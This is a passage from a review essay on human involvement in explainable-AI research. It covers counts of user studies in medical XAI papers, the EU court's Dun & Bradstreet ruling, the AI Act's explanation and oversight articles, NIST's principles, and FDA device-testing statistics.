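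Not every XAI paper should have to include human evaluation, and these counts don't establish what the right share would be. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg say they do not ask every XAI paper to include experiments on human behavior, and they accept simpler substitutes while a method is in early development. Nauta and colleagues mention a concern in HCI that user studies early in design can stifle creative ideas or promote poor ones. Suh and colleagues agree that research using explanations for scientific discovery may not need broad testing, though they believe such cases are a small minority. That may not be true at machine learning conferences, where research on model internals is common.

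Suh and colleagues compare XAI to medicine, in which no company would distribute a new drug without clinical trials. The comparison is a good one, but the rule applies to drugs on their way to patients, and many papers about drugs acceptably report only laboratory work. A count of papers therefore cannot supply the equivalent figure for XAI, which would be the share of explanations in actual use that someone has tested with the people who rely on them.

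The survey of practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues reflects actual use a little more closely, although most of its respondents were academics. Only four of the 34 had used a user study to check whether their explanations were correct. A user study cannot test faithfulness, so this low count is less worrying than it sounds.

### Who took part, and what they compared

A paper can be included in every count above even if its human study shows very little. Suh and colleagues counted any human evaluation, though they thought many were weak. In many papers, participants answered yes or no to whether something was explainable. In others, they chose between the new explanation and one that was plainly worse, with grammatical errors or flawed logic. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number.

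Pičulin and colleagues similarly report that most of the studies in their 607 papers are not reproducible, do not discuss their limitations, do not compare results with a baseline or placebo explanations, and poorly reflect real users and settings.

In the hospital example, one missing comparison is with a baseline group of nurses who see the 28% risk without the attribution. If they did as well as nurses who saw the attribution, the attribution would have added nothing. The other missing comparison is with a placebo group, who see something that looks like an attribution but carries no information about the model, such as the real contributions attached to the wrong features. If nurses with the real attribution trusted the score more than the baseline group did, but no more than the placebo group, the extra trust would come from seeing an explanation, regardless of its content. Without a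 placebo group, a researcher could mistake that trust for evidence that the explanation's content is good.

Participants are often not the people the system is for. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts. Most studies describe participants' expertise incompletely and usually rely on self-ratings. The survey recommends that researchers report education, years of experience, job role and certifications instead. Suh and colleagues saw many papers that had tested students, although the intended users were doctors, pilots or cybersecurity experts. At the conference where they presented their work, a disability researcher told them that developers sometimes test tools for blind people on sighted people in blindfolds.

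Reporting is also patchy in the user studies that *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviews. Researchers often left out participants' age, gender or familiarity with AI, described their procedures unclearly or did not specify what they measured. These gaps make it hard to judge whether a result applies to other people, or to work out why two studies of the same kind of explanation disagree.

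Suh and colleagues also found a number of papers with samples of only two or three domain experts. Whether this is a problem depends on the study's purpose. If a badly worded label confuses one nurse in three, a trial with three nurses has about a 70% chance of exposing it, since 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70. Two or three experts may therefore have been enough to catch some serious faults.

A study with 100 participants can be far too small to measure whether explanations help. Suppose each person makes one decision, half of them with an explanation and half without, and 70% of the first group and 60% of the second decide correctly. The 95% margin of error on this 10-point difference is about 19 points, so the explanation might help a great deal or do some harm. Researchers can narrow the margin by giving each participant many cases, but this doesn't show whether results from students apply to doctors.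 Suh and colleagues are right to distrust broad claims about explainability from a participant pool that is very small or unlike the target users.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on how people rely on AI advice, found that about seven of them, or a third, had simulated the AI. Simulation lets researchers control when the advice is wrong, which is useful for studying overreliance. However, without a working model, a study cannot test whether a method produces good explanations of a real one.

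### Involvement before the design

A nurse who only tests a finished explanation can reject it, but she has no say in which questions it answers. Few reviews examine whether users are involved before that point. The most detailed is Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu's *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024). They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes much of the research in HCI, for XAI papers from 2000 to May 2022. Of 96 results, they kept the 53 that reported at least one study with people, at any stage of design.

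They sorted these studies by the stages of an international standard for human-centered design. Analysis, which corresponds to stating needs, means studying users and their context before designing anything. Production means creating the design, and evaluation means testing it.

| Stage at which people took part | Papers out of 53 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 15 | 28% |
| Production | 6 | 11% |
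| Evaluation | 45 | 85% |
| Both analysis and evaluation | 9 | 17% |

Of the 45 papers that tested a design with people, 36 reported no user research beforehand. Only two papers involved people at all three stages. This sample should show more user involvement than XAI research as a whole, because it included only papers that involved people in some way and most appeared where HCI researchers publish. The share of all XAI papers with prior user research is probably well below 28%, though nobody seems to have measured it.

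Even the 15 papers with an analysis stage did not always consult the eventual users. Seven involved domain experts, including lawyers, clinicians and players of a strategy game. Five involved machine learning specialists, which makes sense when the tool is for them. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the requirements were about the XAI system in general, and none were specific enough to guide interface design. In a few cases, researchers gathered requirements and tested a prototype in the same sessions, so the prototype could not have been based on those requirements and the test could not show whether it met them.

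*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), another survey of empirical studies, describes the same imbalance. It separates studies that start from a research question, such as whether one kind of explanation raises trust more than another, from studies that first identify users' needs through interviews or participatory design and then build and test something. The second kind was comparatively rare. Some of this imbalance is reasonable, because a researcher who wants to compare two explanation formats may have no product to design and would gain little from months of interviews.

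A count of user studies can also miss people's involvement in design. Among the 109 papers that Suh and colleagues scored as having no human evaluation, a small number developed their models with domain experts. Others used data from people to train the model or compared its explanations with human annotations. In terms of the five points, people supplied knowledge in at least some of these projects but did not test the result. Scoring these papers as zero was correct for a count of user studies, but it would be a mistake to cite all 109 as projects that ignored people.

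Explanation methods still need to be tested when domain experts have helped design them. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work by one of their team, which found that domain experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped create.

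## Counts in medicine and other sectors

Medicine has the most detailed counts of who takes part in XAI research. Some reviewers there checked whether researchers had worked with clinicians before design began, which most cross-field counts leave out. Their figures vary widely, mainly because they counted different things.

### Medical imaging from 2012 to 2021

Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022) made the strictest count, in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*. They searched three databases, covering January 2012 to July 2021, for papers that presented and evaluated a "transparent" model for analyzing medical images. They use "transparent" for both inherently interpretable models and black boxes with a post-hoc explanation. Of the 2,508 records they found, 68 papers met their criteria, and two reviewers independently coded each paper.

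None of the 68 papers described formative user research, which means studying users' tasks, questions and context before building anything. Even if the 68 were a random sample of such papers, the true share that describe it could be as high as about 4%. Some teams may also have talked to radiologists and left it out of the paper, or published it separately. Chen and colleagues name five clinical AI projects that did this kind of research, including one on chest X-rays and one on antidepressant treatment. The inventors of explanation methods could have drawn on studies like these, but none of the 68 papers formally described how its authors had arrived at their assumptions about what would make the model transparent.

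Only 30 papers specified their end users, and in all 30 these were clinicians, such as radiologists and pathologists. Another 17 implied that their end users were clinicians, and 21 gave no indication. No paper was for patients or hospital administrators.

Both clinicians and engineers were among the authors of 33 of the papers, but an author list doesn't show what the clinicians did. They may have shaped the explanation, or they may only have provided scans and labeled tumors. Chen and colleagues checked whether mixed teams were more likely to build on clinical knowledge, such as diagnostic guidelines, and found that 39% of them did, compared with 44% of the other teams.

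Three papers reported a test with end users. In the first, eight radiologists looked at explanations, predicted the AI's diagnosis for an image and decided whether they would certify the AI for similar images. In the second, 14 pathologists rated a decision-support tool higher than a model without explanations on qualities such as reliability and detail. Neither study measured how well the doctors and the AI did together. In the third, a dermatologist's input constrained how an algorithm sorted images into groups, and the result was better than the fully automatic version. This study is at least as much about correcting a system as about testing an explanation.

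Four other papers asked one or two experts for their opinion. Chen and colleagues did not count these as user studies because so few people took part and most authors only wanted confirmation that the explanation was correct. This rule is reasonable, but the dermatology study also seems to have relied on a single expert. Counting all seven papers would raise the share from 4% to 10%. The most common way to assess transparency, used in 40 papers, was to show heatmaps or feature rankings and comment on them.

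### Later counts of testing

Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) found much higher figures in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review of 371 papers from 2017 to 2024 that applied XAI to radiological images of cancer, such as CT scans and mammograms. Of these papers, 193 (52%) reported some validation of the explanations. In 104 papers, the validation relied mainly on experts or users. That is 54% of the papers with any validation, but only 28% of all the papers.

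The 28% probably understates how often experts were involved. Another 74 papers used mixed methods, which most often meant expert feedback combined with another check. If all 74 included experts, the share would be 48%.

However, the standard for inclusion was low. Fotopoulos and colleagues describe interviews, surveys and usability tests in which doctors judged whether an explanation matched their own diagnostic reasoning. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, such a test measures plausibility but not faithfulness. Fotopoulos and colleagues also note that the evaluations generally lacked more rigorous tests of fidelity.

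*A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* covers systems that detect cognitive decline from a person's speech. Three studies had experts review the explanations, and three included a user study. The experts considered whether the features were relevant and fitted clinical knowledge. Across the studies with formal evaluations, average ratings were 3.96 out of 5 for interpretability and 3.85 for clinical relevance. Only one study evaluated faithfulness, so an explanation could do well in most of these evaluations by naming speech features that clinicians already associate with dementia, even if the model didn't use them.

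Several differences could explain why Chen and colleagues found 4% and Fotopoulos and colleagues at least 28%. Fotopoulos and colleagues accepted expert feedback of almost any kind. They also included papers that applied an existing method such as SHAP to a new cancer dataset, while Chen and colleagues looked for novel approaches. Practice may also have changed, since 200 of the 371 papers in the later review date from 2024, well after the earlier search ended. Fotopoulos and colleagues give no yearly figures for expert validation, so it is unclear from their data whether it became more common.

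Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 62 papers from 2018 to 2025 on software that advises clinicians. They found that 18 of the papers (29%) involved clinicians. They describe these 18 in their results as having clinical validation through physicians' feedback, usability tests or pilot use, but in their discussion as involving clinicians in "either development or evaluation". Because the first description covers only testing, the figure does not show how many teams consulted clinicians during design.

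The way Abbas and colleagues selected papers probably raised the share. They included only papers that evaluated interpretability, transparency, usability or trust, then scored each one on a ten-item quality checklist and excluded those with fewer than five points. One item was the involvement of clinicians or end users, which could keep a borderline paper in the sample. The rate among all papers on explainable decision support is therefore probably below 29%.

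Counts of XAI papers also leave out medical AI that comes with no explanation. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covers 20 studies, 15 of which did not mention explainability. Three more used explanation methods during development but did not show the results to clinicians. In one of the remaining two, radiologists saw heatmaps, and in the other, health workers saw boxes around parts of the image, with confidence scores. None of the 20 studies tested whether clinicians understood an explanation or whether it affected their decisions.

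### Two figures that are easy to misread

Prentzas and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on medical XAI and chose ten for closer study because domain experts took part in the design, the evaluation or both. Experts evaluated the explanations in all ten and helped with design or development in three. The review states that, relative to the total number of papers, the requirement for a human in the loop is "30% met". The 30% refers to those three papers out of ten, although a reader would naturally take it to mean about 59 of the 198.

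The share of the 198 papers that involved experts is unknown. Three out of 198 would be 1.5%, but that could be too low, because Prentzas and colleagues call the ten "representative" and may have left out other papers that involved experts. The count of three is also uncertain, because one of the papers they cite as having involved experts in design does not appear in their table of the ten. Their abstract says that very few works reported physicians' participation, which is vague but a better summary than the 30% figure.

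The ten papers are still useful as cases. Between one and 21 experts evaluated each system, and several papers tested whether the model agreed with them. For example, one study compared the main factors behind a model's recommendations for laser surgery with those of nine physicians, and reported 92.7% agreement.

The table also shows a pattern that Prentzas and colleagues do not discuss. Only two of the ten systems let users change an input and see what would happen, one for choosing treatment for laryngeal cancer and one for predicting complications of surgery. They are also the only two that Prentzas and colleagues cite as having involved experts in design. Only the surgical system's developers examined contextual information, which clinicians said helped them understand the explanations. Two systems are far too few to show that involving experts leads to better explanations, and a team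 that already wanted an interactive system may have been more inclined to consult experts. Still, one would expect this pattern if clinicians ask for more than a list of contributions when they have the chance.

The other misreading involves the 62 papers that Abbas and colleagues reviewed. Barki, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, write that none of these papers had checked how faithful the explanations were, whether clinicians trusted them, or their "usability in real-world settings". The abstract by Abbas and colleagues does refer to the "absence" of such research, but in the body of the review, 16 papers evaluated fidelity, nine collected clinicians' ratings of trust or agreement, and 18 had some form of clinical validation. The claim might hold if "in real-world settings" applies to all three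 items, because most of this work took place outside routine care. But Abbas and colleagues also mention a small number of pilots inside clinical dashboards or patient record systems, so "rare" would have been more accurate than "none".

### Consulting clinicians before there is a prototype

Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2025), in *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support*, examined at what stage clinicians took part. They searched three databases in July 2024 for studies in which health professionals helped develop an explainable system for hospitals, and found 11, all published since 2020. Because every study in the sample involved clinicians, the review cannot show how common involvement is.

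In all 11 studies, clinicians responded to a prototype or took part in some other way during development. Only four teams had also consulted them before designing or choosing the model. One held focus groups that included card sorting with 21 physicians and anesthetic nurses, and another held focus groups with seven physicians. The other two worked with only two people each at this stage, one through interviews and the other through field observations and design workshops.

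A study with only two participants can easily miss something important. Suppose a quarter of clinicians would ask whether a risk score accounts for a patient's medication. The chance that neither of two randomly chosen participants would raise it is 0.75², or 56%. With seven participants it falls to 13%, and with 21 it is well below 1%. Real participants are not a random sample. In one of the two-person studies, the interviewees were senior physicians, and Van Dort and colleagues cite earlier research showing that senior and junior doctors use decision support differently. Van Dort and colleagues also judged the recruitment strategy unclear in five of the 11 studies, so readers cannot tell whether those participants were typical users or, for example, colleagues of the developers.

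Four of the 11 teams tested different explanation techniques with clinicians. The review's references show that none of these was among the four teams that reported consulting clinicians about their needs before design, although the abstract can be read as saying that the two groups were the same. None of the 11 studies therefore shows whether early consultation changed which explanation a team chose.

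Van Dort and colleagues note that some teams may have involved users earlier without publishing it, or may have reported it in a separate paper. Their review was more likely to miss such work because it excluded studies carried out before a system was in development. Four out of 11 could therefore be too low for projects of this kind. Among all projects on explainable hospital systems, the share is presumably much lower than four in 11, since most would not have qualified for the review.

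| Review | Sample | Years | Point of involvement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 68 papers on transparent models for medical images | 2012–2021 | Stating needs | 0 of 68 |
| Chen and colleagues | The same 68 | 2012–2021 | Unclear: clinicians among the authors | 33 of 68 (49%) |
| Chen and colleagues | The same 68 | 2012–2021 | Testing, with end users | 3 of 68 (4%) |
| Prentzas and colleagues | 10 papers chosen from 198 because experts took part | Up to October 2022 | Design or development | 3 of 10; unknown for the 198 |
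| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 papers on cancer imaging | 2017–2024 | Testing, with experts or users | At least 104 of 371 (28%) |
| Abbas and colleagues | 62 papers on clinical decision support | 2018–2025 | Development or testing, not separated | 18 of 62 (29%) |
| Van Dort and colleagues | 11 papers that involved clinicians in development | 2020–2024 | Stating needs | 4 of 11 (36%) |

### Why tests are more common than early design work

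Testing with experts looks more common in medicine than in XAI research as a whole. Nauta and colleagues found that about 5% of new explanation methods had a user study with domain experts, while at least 28% of the cancer-imaging papers had some expert or user validation. Part of this difference comes from definitions, because the 28% includes validation that falls short of a user study. When Chen and colleagues counted only proper user studies of new methods in medicine, they found 4%, about the same as the cross-field figure. The higher rate in medicine therefore seems to come mostly from informal checks, in which a few doctors look at some explanations and say whether they make sense.

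These checks are easy to arrange when doctors are already on the team, as they were for about half the papers Chen and colleagues reviewed. Checking is also easier with images, because a radiologist can see at a glance whether a heatmap covers the tumor, while a nurse shown the explanation "lactate +14" has no comparable way to judge it.

If this is right, checks should be most common where the images are quickest to read. Fotopoulos and colleagues report expert validation in about 61% of papers on ultrasound, 61% on mammography, 32% on CT and 26% on MRI. This pattern fits, since a mammogram consists of a few images and a CT or MRI examination can contain hundreds. But the percentages are doubtful, because none of the four corresponds to a whole number of papers out of the group sizes given in the review. They may come from an earlier version of the sample, since the team updated its search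 after peer review.

Early design work needs more input than a colleague's opinion, but Chen et al. list several obstacles to getting it from clinicians: clinicians have little time, research with them can raise ethical concerns, developers and clinicians know little about each other's fields, and few developers have training in design. Most of these obstacles also apply to testing, so they cannot fully explain why testing is so much more common. One of the hospital projects also recruited 21 physicians and nurses for focus groups before design, which shows that recruitment is possible.

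The order in which teams do the work probably matters more. Of the 371 cancer-imaging papers, 149 used only open datasets, which anyone can obtain without working with a hospital. A team can download labeled scans, train a model and generate heatmaps before it speaks to a radiologist. Asking for an opinion on the results then takes an afternoon. Asking radiologists at the start what they need would take longer, and the dataset might not contain it.

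Published medical knowledge also makes early consultation seem unnecessary. Sixty of the 68 papers in the earlier imaging review dealt with tasks that clinicians routinely perform, many of which have written guidelines. For example, radiologists describe mammogram findings in a standard vocabulary, BI-RADS, and a developer can build a model that reports the same features. Other teams in that review copied a clinical workflow, such as the one for judging liver fibrosis from ten ultrasound images. Chen and colleagues accept such guidelines as evidence that a design will make sense to clinicians, though they consider repeated user feedback stronger evidence.

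Guidelines are a good partial substitute for interviews. They show which features radiologists consider relevant and what they call them, and they draw on far more expertise than two interviews could. Of the five points of involvement, they cover supplying knowledge. They are less useful for stating needs, because they are written for people examining patients, not for people deciding whether to believe a model's output. A developer can learn from BI-RADS how to describe the edge of a mass, but not whether a radiologist who disagrees with the model would rather see its confidence, similar past cases or nothing at all.

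Reported results may also reduce the incentive to consult clinicians. Of the 68 papers, 62 evaluated how well the model performed its main task, and 41 compared it with a non-transparent model. The transparent model did better in 36 of those 41 comparisons. A team with an accurate model and some plausible heatmaps already had a publishable paper, and interviewing radiologists would not have improved the model's accuracy figure.

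The clinicians who take part are mostly physicians. Abbas and colleagues list the lack of feedback from patients, nurses and administrators as a limitation of the studies they reviewed. Van Dort and colleagues found that nurses took part in four of the 11 hospital projects they reviewed. They did not look for projects that involved patients. A system that alerts ward nurses could therefore count as having involved clinicians even if its developers had spoken only to senior doctors. In Brisbane, the doctors and nurses whom Blythe and colleagues interviewed wanted different things from the same score, so consulting only doctors there would leave a serious gap.

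### Finance, law, education and security

Comparable counts for finance, law, education and security are hard to find, if they exist. The cross-field reviews cannot replace them. Nguyen and colleagues found only seven papers that consulted domain experts before design, which is too few to calculate a rate for any one field.

The medical figures are a poor guide to these fields because the conditions differ. A bank can consult its loan officers more easily than a university team can recruit surgeons, but it has little reason to publish what they say, so a count of papers could miss much of the consultation in finance. Researchers can also write about explaining loan decisions using a public dataset, without contacting any bank. A count that includes many such papers would be weak evidence about the systems that banks use.

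A count in these fields would also need to separate the people who use a system from the people it affects. Loan officers and applicants both receive explanations of credit decisions, and a judge and a defendant may both want a recidivism score explained. Medical reviewers have mostly counted physicians, and a review of credit scoring that counted only bank staff would similarly leave out applicants. It could report frequent user involvement even if no team had asked an applicant what a refusal letter should explain.

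## Legal and technical requirements, and the records of approved products

A person who fails an automated credit check in the European Union (EU) may have a legal right to an explanation, even if nobody has asked applicants what it should contain. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on what that phrase requires.

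### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment on BAILII, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score, and argued that trade secrecy protected any further details. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this explanation did not let CK understand how her score was produced. The company disclosed nothing more, the city authority responsible for enforcement sided with the company, and CK went to court again.

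The Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that the explanation was also false. The information CK had received indicated very good credit, yet the assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. A customer could notice that this explanation was unfaithful, but CK would have had no way to tell if the company had invented a plausible calculation that led to a bad score.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggests that a counterfactual explanation could be appropriate. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to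 the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The ruling therefore requires explanations to be intelligible and faithful. The procedure for trade secrets at least sends the material to a body that could appoint an expert to check whether an explanation is faithful.

Whether an explanation is meaningful should depend on who receives it. The Court compared the words used for "meaningful" in different language versions of the GDPR. It found that the Dutch and Portuguese words suggest usefulness, the Romanian word relevance, and the Spanish and Polish words importance, while the English and German words can refer to intelligibility or value. It treated these senses as complementary, but the ruling does not oblige a company to find out what its customers would consider useful. In Vienna, a court-appointed expert decided what CK needed: the data about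 her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. A statistician could use this list to check a score, but CK might have preferred to know what would have got her the phone contract.

The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court interpreted this broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. An automated credit score counts as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when accepting or rejecting a customer.

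Having a human in the loop can therefore leave an applicant without an explanation. If a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence and makes her own decision, it may no longer count as automated, even though the applicant has just as much reason to want the score explained.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 closes part of this gap. Many of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

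The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right still applies if a loan officer makes the final decision, because the decision only has to be based on the system's output. The organization that uses the system, called the "deployer", must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

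Article 86 excludes AI that helps to run critical infrastructure, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms in society, the article will probably have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already provides an equivalent right. The patient in the hospital example could have no right to an explanation under either law. Article 86 does not cover the deterioration model if it counts as a medical device, and the GDPR right may not apply if a nurse makes the decision.

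BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recalls that the consumer federation successfully called for Article 86, and argues that the explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Consumer groups thus had a say in the law, but this does not give consumers a part in designing any particular bank's explanation.

The duties most relevant to a nurse are in Articles 13 and 14. Under Article 13, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider could perhaps comply without explaining individual outputs if the instructions made clear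 what a risk of 28% means and how often such scores are wrong.

The deployer in the hospital example is the hospital, so instructions that its technical staff understand might satisfy Article 13. Article 14 reaches the nurse herself, provided that the hospital assigns her to oversee the system. The provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
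- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such outputs
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override it
- stop the system

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Of the five points of involvement, correcting the system is the closest to overriding an output. But an override changes only one decision, and the model may make the same mistake with the next patient. Neither article requires a provider to ask nurses what they need, let them shape the display or test the explanation with them. Article 14 leaves the provider to identify the oversight measures before the product goes on sale.

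These duties arguably imply user testing, since a company can hardly know whether nurses interpret its output correctly without watching some of them try. A strict regulator could require such tests as evidence, but a lenient one might accept a well-written manual. In their review of cancer imaging, Fotopoulos and colleagues similarly ask whether developers build systems to meet clinicians' needs or to fulfill documentation requirements.

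Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists December 2, 2027 as the start date for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, medical devices remain in the high-risk group and have until the later date.

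Article 86, by contrast, has formally applied since August 2, 2026. The amended schedule in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* postpones only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before those rules apply.

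### Voluntary standards

The best-known American text on the subject is a 2021 report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that develops standards but does not regulate companies. NIST (2021) proposes four principles for explainable AI:

- "explanation", meaning that a system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs
- "meaningful", meaning that individual users can understand those reasons
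- "explanation accuracy", meaning that the reasons correctly reflect how the system produced the output
- "knowledge limits", meaning that the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident

The middle two principles closely match what the Court of Justice required of Dun & Bradstreet. They are separate, so an explanation that users find clear can still fail on accuracy.

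In the draft, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) wrote that different users will need different types of explanation. According to *NIST Solicits Comments on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the draft, a user's prior knowledge and experience can also affect whether an explanation is meaningful. Developers would have to learn about their users to provide such explanations. But the four principles describe properties of a system and its explanations, and none specifies who should take part in the design.

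Standards for design processes can go further. The international standard for human-centered design, which Nguyen and colleagues used to sort XAI studies, includes an analysis of users and their needs. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

| Text | Binding? | Intelligible result | Human overseer | Users' part in design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes | For the person affected | Not required | Not required |
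| AI Act, Article 13 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | For deployers | Instructions must describe the oversight measures | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | For overseers | Required | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally since August 2026 | For the person affected | Not required | Not required |
| NIST's four principles | No | For individual users | Not among the principles | Not among the principles |
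| Standard for human-centered design | No | Not its main subject | Not its main subject | Includes studying users first |

The EU's binding rules on AI explanations thus require an intelligible result and, for high-risk systems, a human overseer, but they do not require user participation in design. This conclusion is more certain for credit and hiring than for hospitals, because medical devices must also meet separate usability requirements, which may include tests with users.

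There is a reasonable case for regulating the result rather than the process. A company could satisfy a duty to consult users by holding one meeting with two senior doctors, about as much as some of the hospital projects in the review by Van Dort and colleagues did before design. A duty to make the output interpretable for night-shift nurses would be harder to meet if a regulator enforced it. How much harder depends largely on whether regulators ask for evidence from actual nurses.

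### The 8% figure

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the AI medical devices it has allowed onto the market and publishes summaries for most of them, which give some idea of how companies test these devices in practice. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a review of these summaries in which only 8% of radiology devices "included a human-in-the-loop". Because their article is about explainable AI, a reader could easily take this as a figure about explanations.

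*FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviewed devices that the FDA had authorized between November 1995 and June 2024. Of 950 devices, 723 were for radiology, and 717 of those had usable documents. (Fotopoulos and colleagues mistakenly give 717 as the total number of radiology devices.) Of the 717, 56 (8%) included a human in the loop, 208 (29%) had clinical testing, and 33 (5%) had prospective testing, meaning a test on new cases as they arose. Only six devices had all three.

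"Human in the loop" here means that a device was tested with a human operator. Sivakumar and colleagues write that most AI devices work alongside a human, "yet only 56 were tested with any human operator", which is about 8% of the 717 devices. The figure counts tests of the whole device, so a company could have tested one with radiologists without showing them any explanation, and many of the devices may not have offered one.

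Some devices may not have needed one either. The most common product categories in the review were systems for managing and processing medical images. If software outlines an organ on a scan, a radiologist can often check the outline by eye.

*Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* distinguishes standalone tests, which run the software on stored data, from reader studies, in which physicians use it. Companies have an obvious reason to leave physicians out, since standalone tests are quicker and cheaper when nobody has to be recruited. But these tests can't show whether a device is usable or how it affects physicians' work. Sivakumar and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which weaker radiologists did not necessarily improve with AI assistance, so a device's accuracy is a poor guide to how well doctors will perform with it.

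The FDA cleared 97 percent of the 950 devices through its 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Sivakumar and colleagues note that this route does not require independent clinical data on performance or safety.

### Larger counts of approved devices

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers 903 devices from all medical fields that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there had been none for 218 (24%). They contained no statement either way for the other 180. Of the 505 devices with a study, 41 had a prospective study without randomization and 12 had a randomized one. Both counts could be considerably higher, because about half of the 505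 devices had no information on the study's design.

The 56% looks inconsistent with the 29% that Sivakumar and colleagues found for clinical testing. The other specialties in Windecker and colleagues' sample cannot explain the gap. The sample had 692 radiology devices. If 29% of these had a clinical study, that would be about 200, and the other 305 studies would have to come from only 211 devices in other fields. The two teams must have used different definitions of a clinical study, so either percentage can mislead if quoted without saying what it covers.

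The newest count, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. It linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. Twelve had posted results, and three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or daily functioning. The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but the paper's breakdown classifies four as retrospective.

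| Study | Devices | What the team counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717 in radiology | Testing with a human operator | 56 | 8% |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | The same 717 | Prospective testing | 33 | 5% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 in all fields | Any clinical performance study | 505 | 56% |
| Windecker and colleagues | The same 903 | Prospective or randomized study | At least 53 | At least 6% |
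| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 in all fields | Link to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | The same 1,357 | Trial of a patient-centered outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

The title overstates what the count can show. Abulibdeh and colleagues found a trial for only three of 1,059 radiology devices, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues had found 33 with prospective testing in an earlier, smaller set, most of which should also be in the later one. The counts probably differ because Abulibdeh and colleagues identified trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, which would miss any test that a company never registered or linked. They also searched a database of medical papers by device name, but this can miss papers that use a different name for the product. At least three devices have had a trial of patient outcomes, and the true number is probably higher, but it would have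 to be many times higher to change the conclusion that such trials are rare.

Abulibdeh and colleagues attribute the shortage of trials largely to incentives. Investors reward a startup for getting clearance, and insurers may pay for cleared devices without evidence that patients do better. A trial costs money and could produce an unwelcome result. By the same reasoning, companies have even less incentive to test explanations, since they can sell many devices without providing any.

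Even the 34 trials would provide little evidence about explanations. In 28 of them, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect endpoint. A trial that compares using a device with not using one also can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

### What the product records leave out

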